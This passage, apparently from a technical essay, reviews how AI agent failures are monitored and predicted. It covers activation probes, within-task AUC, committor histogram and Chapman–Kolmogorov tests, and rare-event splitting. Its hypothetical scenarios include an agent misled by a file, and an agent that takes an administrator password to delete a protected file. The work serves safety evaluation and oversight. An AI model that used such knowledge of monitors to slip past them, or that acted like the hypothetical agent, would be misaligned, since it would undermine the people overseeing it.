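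One remedy is to follow the same runs from turn to turn. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* for 63,657 coding runs that lasted at least ten turns, using features of the agents' behaviour instead of activations. The AUC for telling apart successful and failed runs of the same task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Runs dropping out can't explain that rise. But an operator monitoring live runs couldn't have obtained the 0.509 figure, because nobody knows at turn 1 which runs will reach turn 10.

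In WebShop, where runs last longer, survivorship probably explains less of the rise from 0.591 to 0.896. Ruan and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement on a fixed set of runs, so the size of survivorship's effect is unknown.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues raise the more serious problem that a probe can achieve a high AUC just by recognising hard tasks. In their example, the same agent attempted two software repairs from the Django project ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could achieve a high AUC on these attempts by ignoring the runs themselves and giving every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

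The ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful one is from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is 0.5 within either task.

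In general, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs are from the same task, then

overall AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC.

In the example, *w* is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For one agent with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it was 0.00068. Raising the within-task AUC from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.0003 to the overall AUC in that case, if the cross-task AUC stayed the same (calculated here). The overall AUC is so insensitive to within-task performance that it is almost useless for judging whether a probe can distinguish two runs of the same task.

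They then tested activation probes on that agent, which runs on the model Laguna-XS.2, and on a second agent, which runs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and fitted logistic regressions to the last token's activation at four layers. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. A baseline used only the run's length so far, in tokens and turns.

The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one configuration, at 0.551, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The length baseline was no better within tasks (0.502 to 0.503), but its overall AUC was higher than the best Laguna probe's at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093. The method seems sound, since it gave an AUC of 1 when the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome and performed at chance on random noise.

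The Laguna test could easily have missed a small effect, such as a within-task AUC of 0.53. It used 142 tasks that had both successes and failures, and had an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of about 0.554. The researchers also left out Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, so the result provides little evidence about long runs.

A within-task AUC near 0.5 can occur because the runs of a task still have similar failure probabilities. Suppose that after five turns, half the runs have a failure probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.55. Ranking them by their exact prefix committors would give a within-task AUC of only 0.55 (calculated here), because most of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. The task's average failure rate would then be close to the correct probability for each run. The AUC could also be near 0.5 because the committors have spread widely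 and the probe fails to detect it. Sampling continuations from several runs of the same task would distinguish these cases, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't do so.

Ruan and colleagues report no within-task AUC, so part of their signal may be task difficulty. Testing on new tasks doesn't rule this out, because a probe can learn that recipes with many ingredients are hard and apply this to recipes it hasn't seen. The rise in WebShop shows that relevant information arrives after round 1, but some of it may be about the task's difficulty. For example, the first search results may show that the product is hard to find. With several runs of every task, they could calculate a within-task AUC.

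The agents' capability may also account for some of the difference. Ruan's models have at most 7 billion parameters, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found across 17 models that weaker agents' failures were easier to predict from behaviour within a task (correlation of −0.66 between capability and AUC). The AUCs for individual models are noisy because the data contain only about 59 same-task pairs per model.

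How much this matters depends on the decision. Knowing that a task is nearly hopeless can be enough to save computation, but the operator may then do better by choosing tasks well from the start. In a replay of recorded Laguna runs with a fixed number of tokens, a policy that chose tasks by their chance of success per token solved 17 to 49 more tasks than one that only stopped unpromising runs. Adding the stopping rule, which used behavioural features, to the first policy didn't help. With simulated monitors, stopping runs after five turns started to help only at a within-task AUC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

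### Predicting success before the model starts

Before the model writes anything, every run of the same prompt has the same context, and so the same activations apart from rounding. A probe at this point can't distinguish the runs, but this isn't an error, because they all have the same prefix committor. Researchers can estimate this committor by sampling many answers, then compare the estimate directly with the probe's prediction.

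In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a model answers a problem correctly. They compared the predictions with sampled success rates on about 3,000 test problems from American school mathematics competitions, using 50 answers per problem from two Qwen2.5-Math models and five per problem from GPT-OSS-20B. The rank correlation was 0.64 for both Qwen models. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.50 at the middle one and 0.40 at the highest.

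With five samples, a success rate can have a standard error of 0.22, so even a perfect probe would have a correlation below 1. As the model improves, more problems also tie at five out of five. Some of the decline may therefore come from the measurement. The same activations were much better at predicting how hard human students had found the problems, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, perhaps partly because those difficulty scores come from large numbers of students.

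Lugoloobi and colleagues also had probes predict whether the majority of five answers would be right, and report that AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. These figures are averages over three sets of problems, and most of the fall comes from the smallest:

| Problems | Number tested | AUC, low reasoning | AUC, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
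| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 |

At the high setting, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUC of 0.375 depends on how those two problems ranked. The AUC did not fall on MATH, but it also fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on the larger set of school competition problems, so longer reasoning seems to make success harder to predict on some problems.

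### Calibrated on average, wrong about particular traces

Subhnil and colleagues studied what a probe can tell once reasoning is under way. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with 144,000 traces per model. For every wrong trace, they sampled continuations from the start and from about every second step, usually eight per point and sometimes sixteen. They then sorted the wrong traces into three groups:

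- beyond the model: the estimated chance of success never exceeded 0.1, even at the start
- lost partway: it was above 0.1 at first, but from some step onwards never exceeded 0.1 again
- near misses: it was still above 0.1 at the last point sampled.

The main probe is a small transformer that takes in activations from all the steps so far and is trained only on whether the final answer was right. Its predictions were well calibrated overall, with an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. But at the last step, it predicted at least a 50% chance of being right for 81% of the larger model's lost traces, whose chance estimated from sampled continuations was 0.1 or less. The figure for near misses was 47%.

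The probe can be well calibrated and still make such errors because only 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong. If it groups a few lost traces with many similar-looking correct ones, a high predicted chance of success is accurate for the group as a whole but badly wrong for the lost traces. The value 0.049 at "edit" is likewise accurate for its group but badly wrong for some of the traces in it.

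The activations contained some of the missing information. A second probe, trained on the sampled success rates of traces that were recoverable at the start, separated near misses from lost traces on new problems with an AUC of 0.91. The two probes differ in several other respects, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the better labels. Still, training on sampled continuations is a natural way to train a probe to detect differences that don't show in final outcomes.

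The researchers also compared this second probe's output with the sampled success rates point by point. For the larger model, the average absolute error was 0.126, compared with 0.109 for always predicting zero. Absolute error is the wrong measure here, because it can favour predicting zero over predicting the true probability. If the true chance of success is 0.05 and we sample eight continuations, all eight fail 66% of the time. Always predicting zero then has an average error of 0.050, while correctly predicting 0.05 has an average error of 0.066 (calculated here). The comparison therefore can't show whether the probe's probabilities are right. The product of errors from two independent continuations, described earlier for saved agent states, would have avoided this problem.

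Of these four studies, only those by Subhnil and Lugoloobi compare probes with sampled continuations. Neither shows that a probe's output matches the prefix committor, and none of the four makes the comparison partway through a tool-using agent's run.

### Whether a change in the output marks the error

If a probe tracked the committor closely, its predicted chance of success should drop sharply at the step where a trace was lost. For the larger model, the predicted chance at that step was only 0.035 lower than at the trace's other steps and 0.005 lower than at other steps of similar depth, so most of the difference reflects the step's position. For the smaller model, there was no detectable difference at similar depths.

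Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to locate the step where the trace was lost. Because these steps tend to come late, they compared the probe with a rule that ignores the content and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. On the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one for 46.9% of traces and the probe for 46.3%, and the probe did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. On the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on success rates, which came within two steps for 42.9% of traces, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

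The activations may still contain the location of the step where a run was lost. The right answer is uncertain with so few continuations per point, and an average of five pointing probes beat the rule slightly under one training scheme. A fault in the data extraction also meant that the activations came from up to 512 tokens before the intended position. For now, there is better evidence for finding that step by resampling. A probe's output can also jump while the risk stays the same, as in the earlier closing bracket example.

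### What activations add to simpler features

All four studies compare their probes with predictors that need less computation. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, run length had a higher overall AUC than the Laguna probes. The table gives one comparison from each of the other three studies, and the probes did better in all three comparisons.

| Study and model | Measure | Activations | Simpler features |
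|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rank correlation with sampled success rate | 0.64 | 0.47 (words in the problem) |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AUC at the end of the trace | 0.81 | 0.77 (11 features of the text) |
| Ruan and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop | Tokens saved when 95% of successes survive | 42% | 10% (5 features of behaviour) |

The probe's largest advantage is over the weakest baseline, Ruan's five behavioural features. These cover properties such as token probabilities, length and error messages, but not the words of the task, so a predictor that read the shopping request might close part of the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues did test a predictor based on the task's words, and on programming problems it did slightly better than the probe for one of six models or settings (0.83 against 0.81).

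Activations seem to contain predictive information that the text features lack. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the text features, the AUC rose by between 0.034 and 0.041. For an operator who already has text features in the logs, that increase is a better guide to a probe's value than the AUC of the probe by itself.

### From a ranking to a probability

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide every prediction by ten, the AUC stays the same, but a run with a failure probability of 0.40 now gets a prediction of 0.04. Ruan's stopping rule works just as well with the divided scores if we recalibrate its thresholds. The divided scores don't work as committor estimates, though, because those are supposed to equal the probability of failure.

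Even a good ranking is hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a probe with an AUC of roughly 0.9 catches 60% of failures and flags 5% of safe runs. Among a million runs, it flags 600 failures and 49,950 safe runs, so a flagged run has a 1.2% chance of failing.

Rare failures also make calibration hard to check. If 0.1% of runs fail, a probe that always predicts zero has an average calibration gap of only 0.001, although it is useless. Checking the runs with the highest predictions is more informative, but there are few of them. If 5 of 100 runs with predictions near 0.05 fail, the 95% confidence interval for their true failure rate is about 1.6% to 11%.

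Developers often add failures to the training data so that the probe has enough to learn from. The probe's outputs then overestimate the probability of failure in ordinary use. If the training data were half failures and the real failure rate is π, the corrected odds are the probe's odds multiplied by π/(1 − π). With π = 0.001, an output of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 0.009, so the corrected probability is about 0.9%. This correction works only if the added failures resemble the ones that occur in use, and failures that a safety team provoked with unusual prompts may not.

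A probe that predicts failure well on one set of tasks may not do so on another. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for GPT-OSS-20B, at its middle reasoning setting, on school arithmetic and tested it on MATH, where its AUC was 0.540. A probe trained on MATH itself scored 0.850. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the corresponding AUCs were 0.796 and 0.844, so some probes transfer much better than others. Lugoloobi and colleagues rescaled their probes' outputs for use as probabilities but don't report how well calibrated the results were.

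A new model version needs a new probe, or at least a new check of the old one, because training can change what each number in the activation vector represents. Changing a setting can also change the committor, even when the weights stay the same. GPT-OSS-20B solved 12 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at its low reasoning setting and 28 at its high one. Ruan and colleagues say developers must update the probe and its thresholds with newly labelled runs when the tasks or conditions shift.

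Changing the agent's software can also make the probe's predictions wrong, even if the model and its context stay the same. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks any command to delete a protected file. Just before the agent writes such a command, its activations are the same as before the update, so the probe gives the same prediction. That prediction is now too high because the filter prevents the deletion, but the error will show up only in the outcomes of new runs.

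## Testing whether a state variable is good enough

We can test whether histories with the same label, risk score or probe output also have the same failure probability by restarting runs or by looking for evidence in existing logs. Restarting is more conclusive but takes much more compute.

### The committor histogram test

Chemists have tested coordinates by restarting simulations since the late 1990s. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, describe the procedure: collect configurations that share one value of the coordinate, launch perhaps 50 to 100 trajectories from each, and see whether the committors agree. The equivalent for an agent has five steps:

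1. Choose a value of the state variable, such as the label "edit" or a probe output between 0.04 and 0.06.
2. Pick many histories with that value at random from the agent's ordinary runs.
3. Restore each history exactly and sample *N* continuations from it.
4. Calculate the share of each history's continuations that fail.
5. Plot the shares as a histogram and estimate how much the true committors vary.

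The shares vary more than the committors, because each share comes from a limited number of continuations. For a history with committor *q*, this sampling noise has variance *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*. Let μ and σ<sub>H</sub>² be the mean and variance of the shares, and σ² the variance of the committors. Then

σ<sub>H</sub>² = σ² + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]/*N*.

Because E[*q*(1 − *q*)] equals μ(1 − μ) − σ², solving for σ² gives

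σ² = (*N*σ<sub>H</sub>² − μ(1 − μ)) / (*N* − 1).

At "edit" in the misleading-file example, μ is 0.049. With *N* = 20, σ<sub>H</sub>² should be about 0.0153, and the formula corrects this to 0.0137, the grouping term calculated earlier. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (Leitold, Mundy and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler correction, σ<sub>H</sub>² − μ(1 − μ)/*N*, which subtracts slightly too much when the committors differ. Here it gives 0.0130, 5% too low.

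With 100 histories, we'd expect about 74 with no failures, 15 with one and one with two. The remaining ten, which had read the misleading file, would mostly have between 4 and 12 failures. If every history had a committor of 0.049, only about 37 would have no failures, and almost none would have five or more. The observed variance is 6.6 times what sampling noise alone would produce. (These figures, like the others for this example, are calculated here.)

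The uncertainty in the estimate of σ² depends mostly on the number of histories. A sample of 100 might contain 7 or 13 misleading-file histories instead of 10, so the standard error of σ² is about 0.004, and more continuations per history would hardly reduce it. We can calculate an interval for σ² by resampling the histories with replacement, keeping each one's continuations together. When the committors are equal, the corrected variance will often be slightly negative. A negative value suggests that the spread is small, and the upper end of the interval shows how large it could still be.

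### Narrow, flat and two-peaked histograms

Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, simulated salt crystallising from water at three concentrations. Their coordinate combines the size of the largest crystalline nucleus with how well ordered it is. For configurations at the top of the barrier, the committors were strongly peaked around 0.5 at all three concentrations, so the histograms were narrow. The disordered clumps of ions around the nucleus still varied in size and were larger at higher concentrations. A narrow histogram means only that differences the coordinate leaves out have little effect on the outcome. Two agent runs could likewise contain very different conversations but have the same failure probability.

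Leitold and colleagues studied a reaction in which a chloride ion displaces the chlorine atom of a methyl chloride molecule in water. The usual coordinate is the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances. They estimated committors for 170 configurations in which this difference was within 0.01 ångström of zero, and the histogram was flat, with values across the whole range from 0 to 1. The histogram clearly improved when they added a second variable to capture the state of the water, which the original coordinate had missed. This variable measures whether the surrounding water is pulling electric charge forwards or backwards along the reaction.

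Leitold and colleagues would expect a particularly bad coordinate to produce two sharp peaks, near 0 and 1. Each configuration is then almost certain to go one way, but the coordinate doesn't show which. This can happen when the real barrier lies along a variable the coordinate leaves out. In the misleading-file example, the histogram also has two peaks, but at 0.01 and 0.40, because even the dangerous histories usually end safely.

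The mean of the histogram can't distinguish these cases. As Ma and Li point out, even a flat histogram has a mean of 0.5. To compare histograms with different means, we can divide σ² by μ(1 − μ), its largest possible value for that mean. The result is 0 if all the committors are equal and 1 if each is either 0 or 1. A flat histogram scores 0.33 and the label "edit" scores 0.29, so by this measure "edit" is almost as poor a state variable as one with a flat histogram.

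A failed test shows that a variable is missing but doesn't identify it. An evaluator can look for it by comparing agent transcripts from the two peaks, but it may not be obvious. Ma and Li describe alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose start and end states chemists define by two angles. In a vacuum, one of those angles didn't matter for the committor, but a third angle did. In water, the molecule's own coordinates were not enough. The missing variable was a twisting force exerted by all the surrounding water molecules. Ma and an earlier co-author found it by automatically searching a list of candidate variables, a method that can only find variables on the list.

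### When failures are rare

Chemists usually run the test where they expect committors near one half, because that is the top of the barrier. Few agent histories get that close to a rare failure, and an operator who waited for a committor of one half would intervene late. The test is more useful at the committor values where the operator must decide whether to let the run continue, which might be 0.001 or 0.05.

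When failure probabilities are this low, 20 continuations per history are too few to show whether histories with the same label differ in risk. Suppose 99% of the histories with a certain label have a failure probability of 0.0005, and 1% have a probability of 0.05. The average is about 0.001, and the risky 1% cause about half of all failures. If we pick 100 histories and run 20 continuations from each, we should expect about two failures among the 2,000 continuations, the same as if every history had a failure probability of 0.001. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains no risky history.

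A better design divides the histories into groups (strata) before sampling, using any feature that might be related to risk, such as a probe output, a past error or an unresolved instruction. Suppose such a feature flags 2% of histories, including all the risky ones, and we run 200 continuations from each of 50 flagged histories and 50 others. About 25 of the flagged histories will be risky, with an average of ten failures each, while the other 25 will have almost none. Finding 25 risky histories by sampling at random from all histories would take about 2,500 histories, or 500,000 continuations instead of 20,000.

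Because this sample contains far too many flagged histories, we have to weight the groups by how common they are in ordinary use. If group *s* makes up a share *w*<sub>s</sub> of histories, with mean μ<sub>s</sub> and corrected variance σ<sub>s</sub>², then

μ = Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>μ<sub>s</sub> and σ² = Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>[σ<sub>s</sub>² + (μ<sub>s</sub> − μ)²].

In this example σ is 0.0049, which is five times the average failure probability μ but far below the 0.29 of a flat histogram. The ratio of σ² to μ(1 − μ) is also small, at 0.02, because when failures are rare, most of the uncertainty about the outcome is chance. For rare failures, σ/μ is more informative, as is the share of all failures that come from the riskiest 1% of histories.

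Stratifying helps only if the feature is related to the risk. If one in a thousand unflagged histories is risky, a sample of 50 unflagged histories will probably include no risky ones.

### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test needs only logs, and it checks a fitted chain instead of individual histories. Let *T*(τ) be the transition matrix over a lag of τ, and *T*(2τ) the matrix counted directly from labels that are 2τ apart. If the labels have no memory, the probability of going from one label to another in two steps of τ is the product of the two one-step probabilities, summed over all labels in between, so *T*(2τ) = *T*(τ)². A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of memory.

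With a lag of one step, the misleading-file example gives these probabilities of having failed two steps later:

| Starting label | Predicted by *T*(τ)² | Observed in *T*(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Read clean file | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| Read misleading file | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| Edit | 0.049 | 0.049 |

A run that has ended must stay in its end state for the rest of the count. Otherwise runs that end after one step would be missing from *T*(2τ), and the last row of the table would be empty.

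Both matrices are estimated from the same runs, so the comparison needs an interval that allows for correlated errors. We can get one by resampling whole runs with replacement and recalculating both matrices each time. Suppose a log has 200 runs, in which 8 of the 20 that read the misleading file failed and 2 of the 180 others did. The observed failure rate after the misleading file is 0.40 and the predicted one is 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.16 to 0.54, so we can reject the chain. Looking at a single number helps here, since the same chain would pass TraceToChain's order test on 200 runs. With a hundred entries in the matrix, though, about five will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so it is best to choose the failure column beforehand.

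The matrix has a failure column only if it treats success and failure as separate states. If the log records just "end" for every finished run, *T*(τ)² predicts that every run will have ended two steps after either file, which is correct. The two matrices then agree perfectly, although the estimated committor after the misleading file is still wrong by a factor of eight.

A single score for the whole matrix can hide the same problem. One common score, the residual, is the size of the difference between the matrices divided by the size of *T*(2τ), where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the residual is 0.24 when failure and safe termination are separate end states. If both kinds of run were a hundred times less likely to fail, it would be only 0.002, but the chain would still underestimate the risk after the misleading file by a factor of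 eight.

Two steps may also be too few, because the two-step matrices still look consistent when a failure comes twenty steps after the file. We can therefore compare *T*(*k*τ) with *T*(τ)<sup>*k*</sup> for larger *k*. Once *k* is large enough for every run to end, the failure column of *T*(*k*τ) is the projected committor, while the failure column of *T*(τ)<sup>*k*</sup> approaches the Markov-model committor. Comparing these two columns matters most to someone who wants failure probabilities.

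### Latent regimes in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) applied the Chapman–Kolmogorov test to states they inferred from activations. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. The comparison used three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge questions.

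The researchers first split each reasoning trace into sentences and recorded the activation vector at a selected layer for the last token of each sentence. They then used an encoder called CEBRA to compress each vector to a few numbers. They trained it to give similar values to neighbouring sentences and different values to distant sentences and sentences from other problems.

They then fitted a switching dynamical system to the compressed vectors, which assumes that the trace is always in one of a few hidden states, called regimes. Each regime has its own linear rule for how the vector changes from one sentence to the next, and the next regime depends only on the present one. The fitting alternates between estimating which regime each sentence belongs to and updating the rules and transition probabilities. They assigned each sentence its most probable regime given the whole trace. The reasoning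 models used about five regimes on average and stayed in the same regime from one sentence to the next about 80% of the time.

To test whether the regimes have memory, Harrasse and colleagues compared the two-step residual with that of randomly shuffled sequences. For reasoning models, the real residual was mostly well below the shuffled one. Results for base models were more scattered. They also compared first-order and second-order chains using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. The first-order chain scored better in the large majority of reasoning-model runs. The paper shows the residuals in a plot but gives no numbers for either test. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a first-order process describes the regimes adequately.

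The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because the regimes come from a model that already assumes a first-order chain. When a sentence is ambiguous, the fitted transition probabilities help determine its regime. Suppose there are two regimes, A and B, each with an 80% chance of continuing, and a sentence lies between two that clearly belong to A. The sequence A–A–A has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while A–B–A has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The sentence would be assigned to B only if its vector were more than 16 times as likely under B as under A. The decoded sequence therefore tends to fit the assumed chain, so the test isn't independent of the assumption it is testing. A small residual still isn't guaranteed, because picking the most probable regime for each sentence can also create memory.

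The shuffled sequences are also a poor standard of comparison. If the shuffling mixes sentences from all the traces, it produces independent draws, which have no memory and so satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation exactly, apart from sampling noise. The shuffled residual then measures only this noise, not how large the residual would be in a process with memory. The real sequences also have an advantage, because the residual is divided by the size of *T*(2τ). With five equally common regimes and an 80% chance of staying in the same one, that size is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for independent draws, so the same discrepancy gives a residual one-third smaller.

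Shuffling within each trace causes a different problem. Suppose half the traces spend 90% of their sentences in A and the other half spend 90% in B. After shuffling, a sentence in A has a 0.82 probability of being followed by another in A, both one step and two steps later. Squaring the one-step matrix predicts 0.70 for two steps. The shuffled data therefore fail the test badly, so a real sequence could do better than them and still have plenty of memory.

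A more suitable comparison would use sequences simulated from the fitted first-order chain, since that chain is the hypothesis being tested. If the real residual is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the regimes have memory. To check whether the test could have detected memory, one could simulate regimes that each depend on the previous two regimes, generate vectors from them, and apply the same fitting and decoding. Tran-Truong and Le did a similar check by running TraceToChain's tests on simulated second-order logs.

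The BIC result is hard to interpret without such a check. With five regimes, a second-order chain has 80 more free parameters than a first-order one. For 10,000 transitions, it has the better BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 368. If each of 500 agent runs of 20 steps had one memory effect as strong as that in the misleading-file example, modelling those effects would raise the log-likelihood by about 39, so the first-order chain would have the better BIC.

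The appendices report several controls, but none addresses these objections. In the closest one, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the model. The regimes then predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule in every setting tabulated, whereas with the true order they predicted it better. This is good evidence that the regimes depend on the order of the sentences. But it doesn't show whether one step of history is enough, because the experiment only compares the true order with a shuffled one.

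In the same experiment, the decoder may have added some persistence. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on school arithmetic, regimes lasted 7.98 sentences on average in the true order and 3.04 after shuffling. If five regimes were equally common and their order were random, they would last 1.25 sentences on average. The longer stretches after shuffling could come from the decoder's tendency to stay in a regime, from some regimes being more common than others, or from traces differing in their mix of regimes.

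Harrasse and colleagues also tried varying and removing the small counts that they add to the transition matrix, with almost no effect on the results. But the decoder uses a first-order matrix even without the added counts. They also trained the encoder without treating neighbouring sentences as similar, and the differences between base and reasoning models remained. This control tests how they compressed the activations but doesn't test how they decoded the regimes.

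A more basic limitation for estimating failure probabilities is that the transition matrix contains only regimes and has no states for a right or wrong final answer. The test could therefore pass even if traces in the same regime had very different chances of success, as with the log that records only "end". The regimes may still carry some information about the outcome. Harrasse and colleagues built a method that starts four partial traces, scores them partly by the regimes they pass through, and continues the best one. On problems that the base model had failed all eight times, this method beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The gain can't be credited to the regimes alone, because the score also uses other features. Harrasse and colleagues don't claim that the same structure exists in agents that use tools.

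### Does earlier history still improve the prediction?

A simpler test is to hold the state variable fixed and check whether anything earlier in the run still helps to predict failure. For example, we can take all the visits to "edit" in a log and compare the failure rate of runs in which the agent had already read the misleading file with that of the others. The ice-nucleation study made a similar comparison when it grouped crossings of the same nucleus size by how many had come before.

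To test several features at once, we can fit one model that predicts failure from the state variable alone and another that also uses the features, then compare their log-likelihoods. Leitold and colleagues did this for their chemical reaction, requiring each added parameter to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 4.2 in their data. Adding the water variable raised it by 79.

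In the log of 200 agent runs, conditioning on which file the agent had read raises the log-likelihood at "edit" by about 16, while the same criterion requires an increase of only 2.6. A test that adds one parameter for the outcome of interest can detect memory in much smaller logs than a test that fits a second-order chain.

Shuffling is useful here if it is restricted to visits with the same value of the state variable. In the example, we keep the 200 outcomes at "edit" fixed and randomly reassign which 20 runs count as having read the misleading file. This breaks only the link between history and outcome that we want to test. On average, one of the ten failures falls in the misleading-file group. Eight or more fall in that group in fewer than one shuffle in a million.

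Visits from the same run share an outcome, so we should use one visit per run or resample whole runs. If we try many features, some will seem to help by chance, so we need new runs to confirm the ones we pick. The features should include the number of steps taken so far, because otherwise a shrinking budget can be mistaken for some other kind of memory.

We can only claim a gain in prediction for the histories on which we measured it. When Leitold and colleagues added a third variable, which tracks the molecule turning inside out during the reaction, the log-likelihood rose by another 19 but the histogram didn't improve. They calculated the log-likelihood on configurations close to the barrier, where the third variable is informative. For the histogram, they selected configurations by the value of the combined coordinate, and many of those were far from the barrier.

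If no feature improves the prediction, the state variable may be sufficient, or the decisive fact may be missing from the features we tried.

### How the tests can disagree

| Test | What it detects | What it needs | How it can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committor histogram | Histories with the same state value but different failure probabilities | Saved histories, a restartable environment and many continuations | The sample misses rare, risky histories, or the restart loses the difference between them |
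| Chapman–Kolmogorov | A fitted chain that mispredicts transitions over several steps | Logs | The matrix omits final outcomes, the lags are too short, or the labels hide the decisive fact |
| Second-order chain | A previous label that helps to predict the next one | Logs | The log is too small for the number of parameters, or the memory goes back further than two labels |
| Added history | A feature of the past that improves the prediction of failure | Logs with outcomes | No feature captures the decisive fact |

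The histogram test can pass at a label where the fitted chain is badly wrong. For example, it passes at "read misleading file" because all runs there have the same committor. Running the test at the next label, "edit", reveals the problem.

If the histogram is narrow at every label, the chain's failure probabilities must be right. The prefix committor is then the same for all histories with a given label, so averaging the one-step rule over those histories gives the equations the fitted chain solves. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test could still fail at some lags, because the labels can have memory that affects only the timing.

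The opposite disagreement, where the histogram test fails but the other tests pass, is more dangerous. When both kinds of file have the label "read", the Chapman–Kolmogorov and second-order tests pass however many runs the log contains. A histogram test at "read" or "edit" would show the two groups if the restart restores the file's text to the agent's context. If the restart restores only the label and picks a file at random, every history will have a failure probability of 0.049, so the histogram will be narrow and this test will pass too.

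## Rare-event splitting with an imperfect progress score

Measuring a failure probability of 0.00001 to within 10% by direct sampling takes about ten million runs, nearly all of which end safely and add little information. To spend less effort on safe runs, splitting pauses runs partway, copies the ones that seem closest to failure, drops some of the others, and weights each remaining run to correct for the copying and dropping. A progress score determines which runs to copy. Any number or label that ranks unfinished runs can serve as the score, such as a step label, a risk rating or a probe's output. All of these can be badly wrong about a particular history, but in splitting such errors make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

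### Splitting in stages

*Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces splitting back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who wanted to know the probability that a particle passes through a nuclear shield. Because few particles do, Kahn and Harris divided the journey into stages and copied the particles that completed each one.

Suppose that when an agent deletes a protected file, it usually does so in three stages: it finds an administrator's password, uses it to open the folder, and then deletes the file. Each stage has probability 0.1 once the agent has completed the one before, so the failure probability is 0.001. We start 1,000 runs, and about 100 find the password. We make ten copies of each at that moment and continue all 1,000. About 100 open the folder. We make ten copies of each of those, and about 100 delete the file. The estimate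 is the number of final failures divided by the number of initial runs and by both copying factors, which gives 100 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.001.

The relative standard error is about 16% if all runs that complete a stage have the same chance of completing the next. With direct sampling of 3,000 full runs, it would be 58% (both figures are calculated here). Some runs may fail by another route, for example by deleting the file without a password. The estimate will be too low unless we count these runs as having passed every stage.

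Hodgson and colleagues point out that the sequence of scores is generally not Markov, even when the process itself is. This would be a problem for a fitted chain, but not for splitting, which continues each copy from its full state rather than from its score.

### Weighted ensemble step by step

Weighted ensemble is a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to generated text. It works as follows:

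1. Start *N* runs, each with weight 1/*N*.
2. Extend every unfinished run to the next checkpoint, with the agent's ordinary settings. The weights stay the same.
3. Group the runs by their progress scores.
4. Choose how many runs each group will have from now on. Each group that contains any runs must get at least one, and the total must be *N*.
5. Within each group, draw that many runs with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each drawn copy an equal share of the group's total weight.
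6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the runs end, then add up the weights of the ones that failed.

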